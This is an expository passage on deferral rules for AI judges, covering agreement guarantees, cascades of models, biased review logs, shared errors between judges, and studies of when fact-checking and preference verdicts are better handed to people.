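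Experts often disagree on some tasks. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research, and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. Human agreement was an estimated 77%, while the best AI judge reported matched the human preference on 60% of pairs. If these are the accuracies on a typical pair, asking a person is worthwhile only when the fee is below 0.17, the difference between the two.

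It is easy to overestimate how well a person matches a panel. If three people give random verdicts on a pair, each of them agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid this by leaving out one person at a time and comparing both that person and the model with everyone else. Let ρ_f be the share of cases on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if the data show convincingly that

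ρ_f > ρ_h − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the higher cost of human work and so acts much like a deferral fee. The model can replace people if it beats at least half of them. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 cases. It gives one answer for the whole task, though, and a deferral rule needs to know on which cases the person is better.

The truth of a checkable fact doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and both people and AI judges can get it wrong. In a fact-checking study reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), individual raters matched the reference label on 75% of sentences on average. Looking for evidence before asking a person may be cheaper. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge first searches the web and flags the case for human review only if it is still uncertain.

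*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests AI judges on people's preferences, on whether supplied evidence supports an answer, and on whether a final answer matches a trusted reference. A developer may need all three standards at once. A deferral threshold that works for one may be wrong for another, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated on both, because the reviewer's accuracy can differ between them.

### Trust or Escalate: a guarantee for the verdicts that remain

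The method of Jung and colleagues aims to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with humans, not to minimize system loss. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement α, and the method withholds some verdicts so that those it issues match the human majority at least 1 − α of the time. It uses labelled cases to set the threshold for issuing a verdict. The guarantee can fail if those cases happen to be misleading, but the probability of this is at most δ, which the user also chooses.

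To set the threshold for one judge, the method uses a few hundred cases with human verdicts:

1. Start with a very high confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and find the cases on which the judge's confidence reaches it.
2. Count how often the judge disagrees with the human majority on those cases.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the small number of cases.
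4. If the limit is no higher than α, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Otherwise, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The allowance for chance makes the test strict. With α and δ both at 0.1, a threshold that accepts 100 cases passes with five disagreements but fails with six, so the judge needs 95% agreement on these cases to guarantee 90% on new ones. Jung and colleagues also tried using the observed rate without this allowance. With GPT-4-turbo judging summaries, the method then reached its target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

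The guarantee holds even when confidence scores are poor, but the system then has to refuse more cases. To improve the scores, Jung and colleagues asked the judge for its verdict five times. Each request included a few example verdicts from a different human annotator, and the confidence was the average probability of the winning verdict. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, this cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. They attribute the improvement to simulating people with different tastes, but labelling the examples with random verdicts also cut the error, to 0.113. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from averaging over varied prompts.

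The full system is a cascade. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5-turbo gets the cases where Mistral-7B isn't confident enough, and GPT-4-turbo gets what remains. If GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. These models are now old, but the statistical method doesn't depend on them. With δ at 0.1 and a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the cascade met the target in 90.8% of the random splits and issued verdicts on 55.7% of cases. On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4-turbo alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. A one-prompt version of the cascade with a target of 80% issued verdicts on 77.6% of the cases at about a fifth of the cost.

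The guarantee covers only the cases where the cascade gives a verdict. Suppose a person who matches the majority 80% of the time decides the remaining 44% of the summaries. If the cascade's own verdicts match it 90% of the time, the whole system does so only about 86% of the time. The refused cases are also hard for people. On the chatbot conversations, with a target of 90%, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the refused cases, compared with 90.2% on the others. Because each case had only three to five annotators, an average of 69% to 75% would side with the majority even if they all chose at random.

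The cascade also doesn't check whether the next judge is better on a particular case, so it can send the case to a stronger, more expensive model that makes the same mistake. And the 90% target is an average over all the verdicts issued, so the judge could meet it while being right on 95% of everyday questions and 60% of legal ones, if legal questions are rare.

The approach that guarantees a minimum may suit someone who will publish the verdicts and can leave some cases undecided, but someone who needs a verdict on every case does better to compare the available decision-makers. *SCOPE* (2026) continues the first approach with a guarantee for pairwise verdicts. It calculates a confidence score by showing the judge the two answers in both orders, because judges can favour whichever comes first.

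### What carries over from joint training

Two-stage training is usually a better choice than joint training for AI judges. Joint training lets the classifier do poorly on the cases it will hand over, but users can seldom train a judge this way if they can reach it only through a provider's interface. Even if they could, it would often be unwise, because within months a newer model may replace the stronger one that the judge defers to.

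A developer who can fine-tune the judge can still make its confidence a better guide to its own mistakes. *Gatekeeper* (2025) trains a small model to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers on cases it gets wrong. This training needs no information about the stronger model, but the resulting confidence can't show whether that model would make the same mistakes.

The part of the theory that carries over most directly is the comparison itself. Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to predict

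z = 1[stronger model right] − 1[first model right],

which is 1, 0 or −1 on each training case. The average of z over similar cases is exactly the difference that the optimal rule compares with the fee.

Their network takes only the first model's output probabilities as input. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, these show whether an image looks like a dog, which is enough to find the cases for a dog specialist. A judge that chooses between two answers produces only one such number, so a rule with no other input has to treat a proof and a rude reply alike whenever the judge is equally confident about them. A deferral rule for verdicts therefore also needs other inputs, such as the subject of the question or the text itself.

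More inputs also make it easier to learn patterns that are due to chance. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that even their small network could overfit badly when the second model's strengths were hard to predict. If nothing in the inputs predicts the stronger model's mistakes, a learned rule can do no better than assume they are equally likely on every input, which makes it a confidence threshold again.

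*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* proves that no yes-or-no label used in place of z contains enough information to find the optimal rule. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) uses such a label, training its deferral model to recognise cases on which the small model is wrong and the large one is right. Suppose there are two types of case, and on a third of each type the judge is wrong and the stronger model is right. On the rest of the first type, the judge is right and the stronger model is wrong, so the judge should keep these cases. On the rest of the second type, both are right, so the stronger model should get them if using it costs nothing. The label is "yes" a third of the time for both types, while the average of z is −1/3 for the first and +1/3 for the second.

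### Which verdicts need a label

Learning the rule requires a sample of cases with the judge's verdict, the verdict of every possible expert and the correct verdict. The correct verdict must come from a source other than the expert, unless the expert's opinion defines the truth. If a company treats its reviewers' verdicts as correct when they aren't, the reviewers appear to be right 100% of the time. At a fee of 0.10, the system would then hand over every case where the AI's estimated chance of being right is below 0.90, including the proof that the reviewer judges worse than the AI does.

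Comparing a judge with a stronger model takes fewer labels than one might expect. On cases where the two agree, z is always 0, whatever the truth is. Let d be the probability that they disagree and q the probability that the stronger model is right when they do. If there are only two possible verdicts, one of them must be right in every disagreement, and the gain from passing on the case is

d · q − d · (1 − q) = d(2q − 1).

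In the first table, the stronger model's advantage is 0.08, which could mean that the two models disagree on 20% of such cases and the stronger one is right in 70% of the disagreements. In a sample of 500 cases, a developer would then need the correct verdict only for the 100 or so disagreements to estimate the advantage. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that AI judges share many errors, so agreement doesn't prove that a verdict is right. But passing a case to the stronger model can't correct a mistake that both models make.

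*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) uses no human labels and sends the stronger model the cases where it predicts the two models will disagree. This works if q, the share of disagreements in which the stronger model is right, is high on every subject. If the stronger model is right in only half of the disagreements on a subject, sending it those cases costs money and gains nothing.

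With 500 cases, the estimated gain of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the stronger model is clearly worth its fee of 0.02 on average. For a single subject with 50 cases, the standard error is about 0.06, and the same estimate would be only weak evidence that the model is worth its fee. Developers therefore have enough data to distinguish only a few types of case. Zhu and colleagues add that the system must be able to recognise the type before it calls the specialist. A category such as "answers that people consider unsafe" is useful for analysing old cases, but a new case doesn't come with that label.

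### Why the log of escalated verdicts is a biased sample

Companies that already hand some verdicts to people could use the log of those human decisions as training data, but the log contains only the cases that the old rule handed over.

Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases. It keeps the 800 on which it is confident, and 95% of those verdicts are right. It passes on the other 200, on which it would have been right 60% of the time. Estimating the judge's accuracy from a log of only those 200 cases gives 60%, but the true figure is 88%. The log also leaves out the judge's 40 confident mistakes. If they all concern one subject with 100 cases, all of which the judge kept, it is right on only 60% of that subject, and a reviewer who is right on 90% would be worth asking even with a penalty of 0.20 per case. A rule can't be trained to pass on those cases from the log alone, because the log contains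 no evidence of the mistakes.

The reviewers' accuracy in the log can also mislead, because they saw mostly hard cases, in an unusual mix. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of tweets rare in the training data, its share of the deferred tweets rose from 47% to 92% with one of the methods they tested. Their experiment with galaxy images suggests that such a mix can itself change people's accuracy.

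When a decision determines whether its outcome is observed, statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a bank that declines a suspicious purchase and so never learns whether it was fraudulent. If an AI judge blocks an answer, no user will report whether it was helpful. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual statistical corrections require every case to have some chance of being labelled. A fixed confidence threshold violates this requirement because cases above it have no chance of being labelled.

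The simplest remedy is to also send a random sample of the kept verdicts for review. If the company in the example reviews one in 20, it gets 40 extra labels, each representing 20 cases in its estimate of accuracy. At a fee of 0.20, these reviews cost as much as eight wrong verdicts. They would also catch only about two of the 40 confident mistakes, so the company would need many batches to find out which subject causes them. It can speed this up by sampling more heavily where it suspects a problem, as long as every case has some chance of being chosen and the company records that chance. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) treats human review as a way to collect labels as well as to settle uncertain cases.

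## Experiments in which AI judges hand verdicts on

In most experiments, an AI judge hands a verdict on when its confidence falls below a set threshold. Few experiments use labelled data to learn which expert does better on which kinds of case. The choice of expert also matters, because AI judges often share the same mistakes, while people tend to make different mistakes from AI judges.

### Sending doubtful facts to people

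Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a threshold on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and give a verdict.

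They ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the judge's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 0.61. This measure was fairly well calibrated.

The human experts were 475 people recruited online, without special training in fact-checking. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among five or six of them was right on 80.6% of sentences (an appendix gives 84.7%), and the AI was right on 87.7%. The combined system kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the human majority:

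| Sentences | Number | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the AI | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| Passed to people | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The first row can be calculated from the other two. On the 280 deferred sentences, people gave about 200 correct verdicts and the AI would have given about 169. The 30 or so extra correct verdicts are 1.6% of all sentences, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

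A threshold works here because the AI's accuracy is 32 points lower on the deferred sentences than on the kept ones, while people's is only 11 points lower. But each deferred sentence needed about 5.5 ratings, so each extra correct verdict took about 50 ratings, or two hours of someone's time.

Jain and colleagues did not train a deferral rule. They chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so 89.3% is probably a little higher than the system would reach on new sentences. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

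### What to show the person who gets the case

A person who receives a deferred sentence could also see the AI's work. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 deferred sentences for three of the ten groups:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
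|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Raters who saw everything over-relied on the AI, repeating mistakes that many of them would have avoided alone. Raters who saw only the AI's overall verdict and its confidence also over-relied on it. With the verdict alone, the drop in accuracy was too small to be statistically clear.

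Quoted evidence with search results was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Search results without selected quotes made almost no difference. Raters who saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, showed no sign of over-reliance, but their accuracy was only 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suggest that some of these raters ignored the arguments, which were about twice as long as any other form of help.

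Raters over-relied on the AI even though they had been warned in the instructions that it could be wrong. They still did so when Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right.

Deferral makes over-reliance more harmful because it selects cases on which the AI is often wrong. If the effects in the table were the same for all sentences, showing everything would work better than showing only the evidence for any group of sentences on which the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The system seldom defers such sentences. A developer who tested both forms of help on all the sentences could therefore choose the worse form for the deferred sentences.

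To see how much the evidence could improve the combined system, Jain and colleagues collected enough new ratings for a majority vote. With evidence, the majority was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and the system's total accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. The system gave about 67 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. But people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the rise from 89.3% may have come from practice.

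### Raters who improve with practice

In the next round, unassisted individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, which suggests that practice helped. On the deferred sentences they reached 74.1%, slightly better than the earlier group that had seen evidence. But the less accurate raters may also have dropped out, which would make practice look more effective than it was.

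Evidence no longer significantly helped these raters. Seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. With majority votes, the combined system was right on 90.3% of sentences when raters had no help, 90.5% when they saw evidence and 88.9% when they saw the full output.

Learning to defer usually treats an expert's accuracy on a given case as fixed. Here the accuracy of unassisted individuals on the same 280 sentences rose from 67% to 74% between rounds, and help could raise or lower accuracy. A deferral rule trained on the first round would underestimate the accuracy of later raters. Models of expert drift can follow such changes, but the system would also need a separate accuracy estimate for each form of help and would have to update those estimates as people improve.

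However, the best threshold barely changed. With the more practised raters and no help, a threshold of 0.7 gave 90.4%, compared with 90.3% at 0.62. The change in the raters therefore mattered much more in deciding what to show them than which sentences to send.

### Copies, complements and specialists

Sending verdicts to another model costs less than two hours of human work per correction, but the other model has to add something. Zhu and colleagues measure this by predicting the correct verdict from the verdicts of a panel of judges, S, and checking how much the prediction improves when judge j joins:

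gain(j | S) = error(S) − error(S with j).

The error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. Suppose two verdicts are equally likely and one judge is right 70% of the time. The best prediction from its verdict has an error of 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21. A second judge that always agrees with the first leaves the error at 0.21, so its gain is zero. If the second judge is also right 70% of the time but its errors are independent of the first judge's, the error falls to 0.181, a gain of 0.029.

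Zhu and colleagues call a judge a copy if its gain is below a threshold, usually 0.005, on every type of case. A complement has a gain above the threshold over all cases together, and a specialist has one on a particular type of case. These roles depend on the panel, so a judge that would be useful alone becomes a copy if the panel already contains another judge with the same strengths.

Their method uses labelled cases to choose which judges to call on every case and which to call only on certain types. This is a learned deferral rule, though a coarse one, because it treats all cases of one type alike. All the experts are models. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best single judge and the full panel:

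| Task | Best single judge | Every judge | Chosen judges | Judges called per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reasoning in a maths solution valid? | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 2.9 |
| LLMBar, with misleading answer pairs | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |
| Which chatbot answer do people prefer? | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |

Complements helped with the maths solutions, and specialists helped with LLMBar. In the third task, no other judge added enough to be worth calling. On some other tasks, such as competition mathematics, calling every judge gave the lowest error.

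To test the effect of redundant judges, Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar panel. Their method ignored the copies. The error of a jury that weighted judges by estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286, because the copied judge now had five votes. A confidence-based cascade had the same error as before, but its average number of calls rose from 2.5 to 3.8 because it also called copies, which repeated the same verdict.

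The choice of specialists was not very stable. Even the most frequent assignments on LLMBar appeared in only five or six of ten random splits of the data. Raising the threshold for adding a judge from the usual 0.005 to 0.02 increased accuracy to 74.4% and reduced calls to 2.0 per case, so some specialists had probably passed the usual threshold by chance.

### Why shared errors cancel the gain

Real judges are rarely exact copies, but they can come close on the cases that matter. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with fast, low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The comparison used 5,003 judgments of whether, or how well, a text met a criterion.

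Jev looks like a good first judge for a cascade. The language models cost 29 to 325 times as much, yet their accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in only 8 of 27 comparisons. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev also tended to be more confident when it was right, though the relationship was fairly weak.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of those seven datasets. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so, based on how often each model gives the same wrong answer on other cases with the same criterion and human label. Higher-priced models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

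Doubtful labels may explain some of this. Of the 72 confident errors on datasets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed, so Jev's answer may have been a reasonable minority view. The language models also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, against 47.9% expected.

Shared errors limit any deferral rule, including a perfect one. Suppose the first judge is right on 80% of cases and the second on 85%:

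| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 79% |
| Only the first right | 12% | 1% |
| Only the second right | 17% | 6% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 14% |
| Accuracy of a perfect deferral rule | 97% | 86% |

Each judge has the same accuracy in both columns. A perfect rule beats the second judge by 12 points when the judges' errors are independent, but by only one point when they are shared, because the second judge is then almost never wrong on a case that the first gets right. In that case, passing everything to the second judge would be nearly as accurate, and the only reason to use the first would be to save money.

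The cascades that Rao and Callison-Burch tested behaved similarly. They applied confidence thresholds to verdicts they had already collected, without training a deferral rule. When they chose the threshold on half the data and tested it on the other half, passing Jev's low-confidence verdicts to a language model never beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points on average, and it did worse on six of nine datasets. Even thresholds chosen using the test answers gained at most 2.0 points. But on seven datasets, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much.

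Cascades that started with Decider gained little for a different reason. Decider was the best single judge on six of the nine datasets, so it usually had no better judge to pass a verdict to.

Shared errors also weaken audits. If a company has a second model recheck a random sample of its judge's confident verdicts, the second model will probably repeat many of the mistakes, and the audit will make the judge look more accurate than it is. People may be better auditors. In the fact-checking study, unassisted individuals were right on 61.5% of the deferred sentences that the AI got wrong, only ten percentage points lower than on those it got right. But the AI had low confidence in all of these cases, and people might do worse on its confident mistakes.

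### From reward models to stronger judges

Developers also use judges to train other models. A reward model is a fast judge that scores a model's answers during training, so its mistakes affect what the model learns. Xu and colleagues sent the pairs of answers on which a reward model was most uncertain to a much larger judge, DeepSeek-R1. This worked better than sending the same number of random pairs. Their method uses only a threshold on the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs to send. As a next step, they suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

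Choosing at random which prompts to hand on can be hard to beat. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) considers systems that generate several answers and use a judge's scores to pick the best. Handing on the prompts with the smallest margins between scores captured only 5% of the gain from an ideal choice of prompts. A small margin may only mean that the answers are about equally good.

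Asking the judge for a 95% confidence interval around each score and passing on the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26% of the possible gain. Scoring the answers several times and using the spread worked about as well. These methods, too, rank cases by uncertainty without a trained deferral rule. The fact-checking system also got its confidence from repeated runs, so repetition seems a sensible first choice when a judge's scores are a poor guide to its reliability.

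People and models can also label preferences together. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared labelling methods by how often they matched the original human labels. A combination of people and language models matched 87% of the uncontroversial labels and 77% of those open to dispute. Adding a retrieval step raised these figures to 93% and 84%. The figures are for whole labelling methods, so they don't show which pairs a person should see, but they suggest that consulting people is less likely to settle a label when the preference is a matter of taste.

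### A task where people still judge better

In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers beat the best model tested, Fable 5, by 77% to 60% at judging proposals for AI safety research, so this seems a natural task to hand to people. The paper did not test deferral, but its results show what a deferral rule would have to handle.

Baig and colleagues report that swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A model might give the same proposal a 0.80 chance of being better in one order and 0.55 in the other. A system with a threshold of 0.70 would then keep the verdict in the first case and pass it on in the second. Averaging over both orders, as Baig and colleagues did when measuring accuracy, is an obvious precaution.

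The type of pair may be a better guide. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Given its overall accuracy, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this.

Researchers agreed with about 80% of the labels for both types of pair. At a fee of 0.20, it would be worth asking a researcher about pairs that share a question, but not about the others. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle this. Hiding the question from the models is worth trying first, since it raised their accuracy on pairs that share a question by 17 points and doesn't require a researcher.

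The human advantage also depends on how Baig and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept only those where one researcher, after discussing the proposals with a colleague, felt strongly and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion and without these filters, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. A system that hands a typical pair to a researcher would therefore often get an opinion that the next researcher wouldn't share, and it can't identify the pairs researchers feel strongly about until it has asked them.
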